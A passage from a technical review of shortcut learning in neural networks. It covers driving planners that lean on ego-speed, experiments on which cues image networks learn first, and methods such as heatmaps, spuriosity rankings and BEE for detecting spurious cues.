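They also edited VAD's inputs. Blank camera images made its perception fail completely but hardly changed its plans, while a false speed of 100 metres per second made the plans wildly impractical. This is direct evidence that VAD's plans depended mainly on the car's own motion, which the usual score did not reveal. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) similarly suggests that the gains of newer planners built on vision-language models may come from shortcuts in language.

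The alternative is closed-loop testing, in which the planner drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested UniAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars. UniAD crashed in two thirds of the scenarios. It hit the stationary car in 31 of the 80 scenarios that had one.

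Look then replaced only UniAD's planning stage with hand-written planners that received the same detections. The best of them hit the standing car in 13 of the 80 scenarios. This planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD hit any car, so UniAD's perception supplied enough information to avoid the crash in those runs. The learned planner was at fault there, but Look didn't test which cues it used, and a shortcut is only one possible reason.

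The hand-written planners also rank differently in the two kinds of test. The planner with the lowest L2 error on nuScenes (0.735 m) scored 34.9 out of 100 in HUGSIM, while the planner with the highest HUGSIM score (41.8) had an L2 error of 0.871 m.

### Subtracting the influence of context

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove causal confusion during training. Its causal diagram has three parts: the scene as the planner represents it, the plan, and the wider context, such as being at a junction. The planner should learn how the scene affects the plan, but the context affects both, which creates a second, spurious link between them. For example, if other cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at junctions. It could then brake at an empty junction or react late to a braking car elsewhere.

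The standard remedy in statistics is backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Here, do(S) means setting the scene by intervention instead of observing it. The formula weights the scene's effect in each context z by how common that context is overall, whereas ordinary training in effect weights it by how often the context occurs with that scene.

Suppose that a driver brakes hard behind a braking car 90% of the time at junctions and 50% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of the recorded cases happened at junctions, the recordings show hard braking in 82% of cases. If junctions make up only 20% of all driving, the adjusted figure is 58%. The difference is due to the junctions. (These numbers are invented.)

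Nobody has a list of all the contexts in a driving dataset, so Tang and colleagues approximate one. They run a trained VAD over the training data and collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and the movements of other road users. Clustering reduces these to 10 typical examples for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for movements. The researchers then train a new network from scratch. At several points in this network, an added module estimates how much of a description the typical examples could have predicted and subtracts some of that predictable part. The examples stay fixed because training could otherwise shrink them to zero and make the subtraction meaningless.

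CausalVAD builds on VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD. Compared with VAD-tiny, it reduced the L2 error on nuScenes from 0.74 to 0.54 m and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. On turns, which are rare in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 m. These are open-loop results, so they share the weakness that Li and colleagues found.

Tang and colleagues also tested the reliance on speed directly by setting the speed input to zero. The error rose to 6.94 m for VAD-tiny and 4.80 m for CausalVAD. Both errors are about nine times what they were with the correct speed, though the researchers present CausalVAD's lower error as evidence of much greater robustness. When the false speed was 100 metres per second, CausalVAD did clearly better, with an error of 6.01 m against 18.31 m for VAD-tiny.

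Another test added noise to the planner's information about other road users. With the strongest noise, CausalVAD's error rose only from 0.54 to 0.63 m, while VAD-tiny's rose from 0.74 to 0.98 m. This may mean that CausalVAD had dropped a spurious link, but a planner that took little notice of other cars would also show a small increase in error.

The gain was modest in closed-loop tests, which are better evidence. In the Bench2Drive simulator, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%, while DriveMoE, a system specialised for closed-loop driving, reached 48.6%. Tang and colleagues describe their method as an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that it isolates causes. A learned setting controls how much to subtract. It is trained on the same recordings and with the same loss as the original VAD, so the method has no information from outside the data about which links are spurious.

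### Checking a trained planner against physics

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that driving data alone can't show whether a cue is a true cause. Suppose that drivers in every recording slowed down near mailboxes, whether in sun, rain or darkness. Removing a mailbox from the scene would change the output of a planner trained on these recordings, just as removing a true cause would. The effect would be equally strong in all conditions, which researchers usually take as a sign of a true cause. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same correlation.

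They therefore bring in a source of information that doesn't depend on how often things occur together: whether an object could physically get in the car's way. Their audit works on a finished planner without retraining it. For each detected object i, it makes two measurements:

- The influence, Iᵢ, is how far the planned path moves when the program deletes the object from the planner's input, scaled so that the most influential object scores 1.
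- The physical relevance, ρᵢ, is high if the object is in the car's path or would soon collide with it, and close to zero if it stands still off to the side. It also depends on the type of object and the detector's confidence.

The basic score is Iᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), where Iᵢ is an object's influence on the plan and ρᵢ is its physical relevance. The score is high only for objects that change the plan but couldn't matter physically. An extra factor raises it if the influence varies between conditions such as rain and sun. Objects with a relevance of 0.6 or more are exempt.

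Real recordings don't come with a list of the planner's shortcuts, so the researchers first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes. They wrote a simple planner that braked for real hazards, for mailboxes in all conditions, and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of the spurious dependencies, and 95% of the objects it flagged were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.92. Flagging every influential object scored 0.50 because it also flagged the real hazards. Flagging objects whose influence varied between conditions scored 0.14. As expected, this method missed the mailboxes, because the planner braked for them in all conditions.

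Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, a physically relevant object moved the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly responded to the right objects. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as the average relevant object (4.6%). The researchers describe this as occasionally severe reliance on spurious cues. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it sets the largest of about 40 values in each frame against an average.

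Deleting the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take the small change as further evidence that L2 error doesn't reflect which cues a planner uses. The increase could also mean that some of the deleted objects had been useful.

The audit covers only objects that the planner's own detector reports, so it can't flag daylight, the car's speed or a light on the dashboard. In the artificial scenes, it also sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because the vehicle's position and speed didn't yet make it look like a hazard.

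### Cues that a careful driver would also use

Some of these cues are legitimate evidence. Li and colleagues grant that speed and acceleration should help a planner, since a car's position in one second depends heavily on its current speed. A planner that responded strongly to a false speed might be doing what a good driver would do with a broken speedometer and no other clue. The same objection applies to two of Ding and colleagues' tasks, since human drivers also expect pedestrians to wait for a green light and trucks to be slow, and would also do worse where neither was true.

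Physical relevance is also too narrow a standard. An ice-cream van parked at the kerb is outside the car's path, so the audit would give it a relevance near zero. A careful driver slows down anyway, because a child may run out from behind it. If a planner had learned to do the same, the audit could flag the van as a spurious cue, and deleting it would make the car less safe.

The objection is weakest for the dashboard light. The light shows only what the driver has just done, so once the policy is driving, the light gives it no new information about the road. The objection is also weak for VAD's blank images, because a good driver who suddenly couldn't see would not keep nearly the same plan.

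For speed, trucks and ice-cream vans, the better test is to check how the planner responds when the cue suggests one action and the road requires another. A planner can reasonably use the car's speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds, as long as it still brakes for a stopped car ahead. An engineer can test this by keeping the speed fixed and adding or removing the stopped car. If the plan stays the same, the planner is relying on speed instead of what is on the road.

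## Laboratory tests of which cue a network learns first

A planner receives the car's speed as a single number, but it has to detect a stopped car ahead from thousands of pixels. The second cue is much harder to extract, and this may affect which cue the planner learns as much as each cue's reliability does. Recorded drives can't separate the two effects, because nobody controls how often the cues agree. In a laboratory, researchers can train a network on images built so that several cues predict the label equally well, then test it on images where the cues disagree to see which one it learned.

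### Colour wins over shape

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ran such a test with drawings of simple shapes on a black background. The drawings varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, but in the training set all four changed together. For example, one class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue triangles. A network could therefore label every training image correctly using any one of the four cues.

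The test images included all the other combinations, such as small blue squares. The researchers computed a separate accuracy for each cue, counting that cue's class as the right answer. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue. All three designs scored close to 100% for colour. A plain fully connected network and a vision transformer used only colour, while a ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten runs with different random starting weights. When the researchers left colour out, size became the dominant cue.

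Scimeca and colleagues measured how simple each cue was by training ResNet-20 networks of different widths on one cue at a time and finding the smallest network that could fit the labels. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even their largest network, with 273,000 weights, failed to fit orientation. This order matches the networks' order of preference for the cues. The researchers' explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To support this, they took a network that already classified by shape, shifted its weights at random and resumed training. The further they shifted the weights, the more the network came to rely on colour. With only four cues, though, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

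In 2026, a researcher used experiments on text to turn this kind of ranking into a measurement called feature strength. The researcher fine-tuned a small language model to sort passages into two unnamed classes, such as Spanish computer code and English prose, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language. After 1,326 such tests among 37 features, the researcher gave each feature a rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicted how strongly the model would favour one feature over the other. In 92.4% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the ratings correctly predicted which feature the model would favour.

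The ratings were only weakly related to those for a simpler classifier that used the same model's internal activations, so a cue's strength depends on the learner as well as the cue. These results are less certain than the others in this section because AI agents did much of the work, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

### Texture against shape

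For several years, the best-known result of this kind was that networks trained on ImageNet favor texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these images to people and to four ImageNet-trained networks. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

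A network can classify many ImageNet pictures without learning overall shape. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When the same BagNet design was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its five best guesses included the right class only 10% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time in the test where shape and texture conflicted.

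The claim that such networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks too strong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several flaws in the original test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture a larger share of the picture. It also carried over colours and pieces of outline from the texture image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

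Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

| Viewer | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
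|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mostly on local shape. However, the columns aren't strictly comparable, because by the researchers' measurements the filter leaves about half of a picture's texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of its shape. It is safer to compare rows. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, and better training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after shuffling.

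Colour hardly matters in this table, although it dominated in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, probably because cars and cats come in many colours, so colour predicts little on ImageNet. Road signs are closer to the simple drawings, because their colours narrow down the class.

### When a network ignores the better cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far the preference for simple rules, or simplicity bias, extends. They stacked a picture of a handwritten digit on top of a picture of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

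Four common networks reached 100% accuracy on test pictures of the same kind. Replacing the vehicles with randomly chosen ones did not change their accuracy, but randomizing the digits lowered it to chance. The networks had learned nothing useful for telling cars from trucks, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, could do so with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In a second experiment, the simple cue was also the less reliable one. The data were lists of numbers. A single threshold on one number gave the correct class 95% of the time. The other numbers always indicated the correct class, but their values for the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a network needed several thresholds to use them. Networks trained on all the numbers relied only on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data from the same source. Networks trained without it learned the banded numbers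 and scored 100%.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such extreme results come from partly artificial datasets, because nobody has a general definition of a feature in ordinary photographs. Natural images rarely divide so cleanly into an easy half and a hard half.

An easy cue can also be almost invisible to people. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, wanted to stop others from training networks on people's images without permission. For each class in CIFAR-10, they chose one pixel position and set it to the same extreme colour in every training image. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.01% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A similar cue could arise by accident if all pictures of one class came from a camera with a faulty pixel.

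A ResNet-18 trained on clean images labelled 99.5% of the altered images correctly, so they still contained nearly everything a network needed. For networks trained on the altered images, a larger size didn't help, and accuracy stayed between about 15% and 22% for networks with 370,000 to 146 million weights. Accuracy rose with two common ways of varying the training images, both of which make the altered pixel less dependable. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 61.7%, and combining it with RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 79.7%. Cutout helped less when Wu and colleagues changed two to four pixels per image instead of one.

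### Why a bright cue leads at the start

The simplest model that shows this effect is logistic regression, which amounts to a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get an output f, and converts f into a probability. If the two labels y are +1 and −1, the cross-entropy penalty for one example is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−y·f))

Suppose that each feature has the value +s or −s, and that its sign agrees with the label with probability q. Here s is the feature's size, for instance how bright a lamp is compared with the outline of a sign. Training changes each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

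y·xᵢ · 1/(1 + e^(y·f))

The fraction is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label, so examples that the model gets confidently right have little effect. At the start all weights are zero, f is zero, and the fraction is ½ for every example. The product y·xᵢ is +s when the feature agrees with the label and −s when it doesn't, which averages s(2q − 1). After one small step with learning rate η, the weight is therefore ½·η·s(2q − 1). The model then multiplies this weight by the feature's value, which has size s, so the feature contributes

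½·η·s²(2q − 1)

to the output. Size counts twice because a large input both produces a larger change in the weight and gets multiplied by it. The table compares a core feature with a brighter but less reliable one. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the two features make their errors independently.

| Feature | Size s | Reliability q | Early contribution, s²(2q − 1) | Contribution after very long training, ln(q/(1 − q)) |
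|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| Bright and spurious | 3 | 0.95 | 8.1 | 2.9 |

Early in training, the spurious feature contributes about eight times as much as the core feature, and the model's prediction matches the spurious feature whenever the two disagree.

This lead also slows down learning of the core feature. Suppose the model has learned to use the bright feature alone as well as possible, and gives 95% probability to the label it indicates. The fraction in the formula is then 0.05 for the 95% of examples where the bright feature is right, and 0.95 for the rest. Its average is 0.095, down from 0.5 at the start, so the core feature's weight now grows at about a fifth of its original speed. Half of this growth comes from the 5% of examples where the bright feature is wrong. Without those examples, the growth would keep slowing as the model became more confident.

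But with exceptions in the data, the pull never disappears, and logistic regression eventually reaches the values in the last column. The core feature then outweighs the bright one, and the formula no longer includes s. In this simplest case, brightness determines which feature has more weight early in training, but not at the end. A lasting shortcut needs another cause, such as engineers stopping training early, or the network having nonlinear hidden layers or being able to memorise the exceptions.

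### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the size of a cue's signal, s, depends on the layers as well as the picture, because each layer amplifies some features of its input and weakens others. Training strengthens the features that already reduce the loss, so a cue with an early lead can grow larger in the later layers and extend that lead.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in training, represented by q in the derivation. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue, which increases with s, among other things. Using a second cue can be justified if it adds information, so the researchers counted a network's reliance on a cue as bias only where it exceeded that of the statistically best classifier for the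 same data.

In the artificial data, the core cue was right 90% of the time. A second cue was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, and a small network was clearly biased towards it. The bias increased with the number of hidden layers. Networks with linear units, which only multiply and add, had little bias, as the derivation would suggest.

They also derived an approximate rule that a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's size and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first is about 1.24 times as large. The rule predicts which cue the network favors but not how strongly, and the preference may be slight near that size ratio.

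Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They drew a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive, if the size ratio was four. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks rely on them. On Waterbirds, the network was more accurate on birds in the wrong setting when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

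A cue's availability depends on more than its area, since one pixel out of 1,024 was enough in Wu and colleagues' work. Within each class, the pixel always had the same position and the same extreme colour, which presumably made it easy to extract. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. When *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how often a shortcut agreed with the label, the shortcut's measured availability rose with the agreement.

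### Memorising the exceptions

Even logistic regression can keep a shortcut permanently if it also has many noise inputs. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a core feature that always matched the label, one was a shortcut ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model got every training example right but scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data didn't bring it above chance.

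The model had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the roughly 100 exceptions by their noise. The linear models that Hermann and colleagues tested had no noise inputs, which probably explains why they showed so little bias.

Memorising examples can require smaller weights than using a perfect feature. The cross-entropy penalty approaches zero without reaching it, so training keeps pushing the outputs up. When some set of weights can classify every example correctly, training moves towards the solution that gives each example a sufficient output with the smallest weights overall. A cue that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same output. Puli and colleagues prove that, with enough noise inputs and few enough exceptions to the shortcut, the solution with the smallest weights relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

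Larger networks can memorise more training examples. For *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths to recognise blond hair. They weighted the examples so that the few blond men counted as much in total as any other group. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The widest networks made no errors on the training images but misclassified more than 60% of test images in their worst group, even though their average accuracy was better. Once a network has memorised an example, giving it extra weight has little effect.

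Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise. Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples, and the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of them. The network can read this attribute almost perfectly, so relying on it leaves 300 exceptions to memorise. The core feature is noisy, and relying on it gives the wrong answer for about 16% of examples, or roughly 480, so the shortcut leaves fewer to memorise. If the attribute matches the label only half the time, it leaves 1,500 exceptions, and the core feature leaves fewer. In that balanced case, they found that large networks did better than small ones on the worst-performing group.

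These results don't mean that small networks are safer in general. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size under standard training, which omits the extra weights. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) later tested several designs under standard training and found that larger networks did no worse on the rarest groups. Among networks already trained on other images, larger ones did better on Waterbirds.

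### Whether the data, the algorithm or the task is at fault

Researchers disagree about what these experiments imply, and some attribute shortcut learning to the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues changed only the training images, a ResNet-50 went from choosing shape 22% of the time to 81%. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups, the harm from larger networks disappeared. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) adds a proof that, in the regression models it studies, relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source, as it did in the amber-light example.

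Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the training algorithm. In their example, the core feature is always right and the shortcut adds no information, so the data already favour the right rule. When they changed the training penalty so that it no longer rewarded ever larger outputs, reliance on shortcuts fell in several vision and language tasks, even though the data were unchanged. Shah and colleagues' experiment is further evidence, because no fault in the data explains why their networks ignored perfect cues for one that was right 95% of the time. Balanced data may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a preference for simplicity could put one group at a disadvantage because its examples were harder to learn, even with no obvious shortcut present.

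A third view is that the task is underspecified. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training set that Scimeca and colleagues built indicates which cue is intended, and an algorithm that learned shape would fail if the intended cue were colour. The text experiments of 2026 support this view. When the prompt stated which feature defined the classes, the fine-tuned model usually moved towards that feature, even though the training passages didn't distinguish the two. An ordinary image classifier has no input for such an instruction. But underspecification can't explain why networks of such different designs all learned colour, so something in the networks or their training must also favour it.

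Each view fits a different kind of training set, and counting the exceptions helps show which applies. If a set of street images has no exceptions, meaning no unlit warning beacons and no vehicles with hazard lights on, it can't show whether the light or the shape defines a sign, and the engineer has to add such images or specify the task differently. If it has exceptions and every sign is clearly legible, shape already predicts the labels better than light does, and a better training method may be enough. If many of the signs are too distant or dark to read, using the light can raise average accuracy on those images, so methods that maximise average accuracy will tend to use it.

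## Searching a trained model for unknown shortcuts

An engineer can count exceptions only for a cue that someone has thought of, and people can't see some of the cues that networks use. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the faint traces that a camera and its software leave in a picture's pixels, for example through the lens aperture, sharpening or JPEG compression. It looks for these traces in vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use.

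### Traces of the camera

People photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Any trace of a long lens in an image is therefore weak evidence for "football", and a model can learn to use it.

The researchers tested for such traces by freezing an encoder and training a simple classifier to predict the camera settings from the encoder's features. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression (out of six) 37.3% of the time and the camera manufacturer (out of nine) 23.8% of the time. Guessing would give about 17% and 11%.

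Features can contain a trace that has no effect on the answer, so a second test measured how much the answer depended on the trace. It labelled each test image from the training images most similar to it. The researchers recompressed the training images so that either the right class or the wrong classes shared the test image's compression, and accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two cases. A similar test with two types of camera, such as phones and digital cameras, gave a difference of 3.5 points.

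They then strengthened the link on purpose by assigning one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varying the share of images that followed this rule. The larger the share, the more a newly trained ResNet-50 relied on compression. When the link was strong, the network did better on test images compressed by the same rule and worse on the original ones. It also got better at telling camera manufacturers apart, although the researchers had changed only the compression. This suggests the network had learned to use low-level traces in general.

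Stojnić and colleagues warn that encoders with this weakness are fragile when cameras change, but they didn't test a driving system. If a carmaker's pictures of roadworks came mostly from cars with an older camera, traces of that camera would count slightly in favour of "roadworks", and cars with a new camera would be slightly less likely to detect roadworks. A test set from the older cars couldn't reveal the problem. The effects measured on ImageNet are a few points, but a change of camera affects every frame. The carmaker could check by mounting both cameras on one car and comparing the network's outputs.

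Randomly blurring the training images, changing their colours and turning some grey reduced the compression effect from 2.7 to 1.4 points and the camera effect from 3.5 to 1.6. Overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while accuracy on sketches of the same classes rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. A carmaker couldn't use this method unchanged, because colour is a core feature of a traffic light.

### What heatmaps show to someone who doesn't know the cue

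The usual tool for finding an unsuspected cue is a heatmap. The simplest kind uses the same mathematics as training, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. The pixels with the largest effect appear brightest. Some variants are designed to make the heatmap clearer, such as SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. A person then has to judge whether the bright areas are a good reason for the model's answer.

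Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a model's shortcuts without knowing what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a model "spurious" only if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models whose answers switched less than 10% of the time.

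Four heatmap methods did fairly well when the image contained the tag. On hand X-rays, the spurious model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag (1 means identical). But the normal model's heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, these false alarms scored 0.73 to 0.81, nearly as high as the correct detections. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and a camera trace would probably be even harder to detect because it covers the whole picture.

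An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such hand X-rays, the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no useful warning. The three lower figures show that the heatmaps differed, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. However, an engineer with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and comparing heatmaps can't locate a tag that isn't in the image.

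The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
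|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people less confident in the spurious model but didn't lead them to reject it. Only the group with both the warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so it can confirm only shortcuts the user already suspects.

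### Ranking images by a spurious neuron

A heatmap explains one image at a time, and a cue is easier to recognise when it recurs across many. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the neurons in the last layer before a network's output, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Their search has four steps:

1. Take a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its images, because people find its heatmaps easier to read.
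2. For each class, pick the five neurons that contribute most to the class's score.
3. Show people the five images of the class that activate each neuron most, with heatmaps, and ask whether the neuron responds to the object itself or to something else.
4. Sort the images of each class by how strongly they activate the neurons that people marked as spurious.

The score for the sorting, called spuriosity, is

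(1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here S is the set of spurious neurons for the class, rᵢ(x) is how strongly image x activates neuron i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. An otter surrounded by water gets a high score, and an otter on land gets a low one.

People judged 5,000 class-neuron pairs on ImageNet and marked 630 as spurious, across 357 of the 1,000 classes. Moayeri and colleagues then tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of these classes. Every model was 10 to 30% less accurate on the low-ranked images. The models also tended to have large accuracy gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers take this as a sign that the data matter more than the training method.

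The ranking doesn't keep the rest of the picture fixed, so some of the gap may have other causes. For example, an otter on land might also be further away or partly hidden. In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images that showed most of the car's body, because the body is also evidence for ImageNet's various classes of car. Many of these images showed a whole car, so the label "car wheel" was doubtful.

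This takes considerable human work, but the work consists of small, quick judgements. For a new dataset, engineers can keep the same neurons and retrain only the final layer, which takes minutes. The researchers did this and found that a hair-colour classifier was responding to skin colour.

The search can miss a cue that the five strongest neurons don't respond to, that only other networks use, or that people don't recognise in the sample images. It would probably miss a camera trace for the last two reasons, because training a network to resist tiny changes discourages it from using faint pixel patterns, and people are unlikely to recognise them. If every image of a class contains a cue, so do the lowest-ranked images, and accuracy on them can't show whether the network relies on it.

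### Reading suspicious concepts from a classifier's weights

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) present BEE, a method meant for data in which the shortcut never fails. They point out that methods which search a model's errors for a common theme need images on which the shortcut fails. If every picture with firemen also shows a fire engine, a model that relies on firemen to recognize fire engines makes no errors for such a method to find.

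BEE uses a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. BEE first sets each class's weights to the vector for its name, such as "fire truck". It scores an image for a class by multiplying the image's vector by the class's weights, number by number, and adding up the results. Standard training then adjusts only these weights. If firemen help to predict the label, the weights for "fire truck" move towards the vector for "firemen".

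To detect this movement, the program needs a list of candidate concepts. A captioning model describes the training images, another program extracts common phrases from the captions, and a language model and a dictionary remove phrases that are related to any class. For each remaining concept c, with vector M(c), and each class k, with trained weights wₖ, the score is

wₖ·M(c) − minⱼ wⱼ·M(c)

The second term is the lowest match between the concept and any class. To use invented numbers, suppose "firemen" has a match of 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with the class it fits least. Its score is 0.25. If "daylight" also has a match of 0.30 with "fire truck" but its lowest match with any class is 0.28, its score is only 0.02. The program sorts the concepts by score and cuts off the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

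Nearly every concept will match at least one of the 1,000 classes poorly, so a high score doesn't show that a concept is tied to a single class. The team's website, bit-ml, describes a stricter version of the score that subtracts the highest match among the other classes.

Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to check some of the suspicious concepts. A CLIP-based classifier recognised a peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures of the bird alone. In 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen, it was right 5.3% of the time and labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. Accuracy on the same pictures also fell for other ImageNet networks, to 30.1% for ResNet-50 and 81.5% for Swin-B, a transformer.

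Adding firemen also makes the picture more crowded, which could lower accuracy by itself, but that wouldn't explain why the wrong answer was nearly always "fire truck". Another example is weaker. When shrimp and pasta were added to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the answers were "American lobster", the class that BEE had linked to shrimp. More than half the pictures got another wrong label, possibly because of the pasta, since ImageNet has a class for carbonara.

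In a further test, the researchers deleted every exception from the Waterbirds training set, leaving all waterbirds on water and all landbirds on land. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%. Penalising the classifier for linking BEE's concepts to one class more than another raised this to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen concepts. BEE had therefore found useful names for the shortcut even though the training set contained no exceptions.

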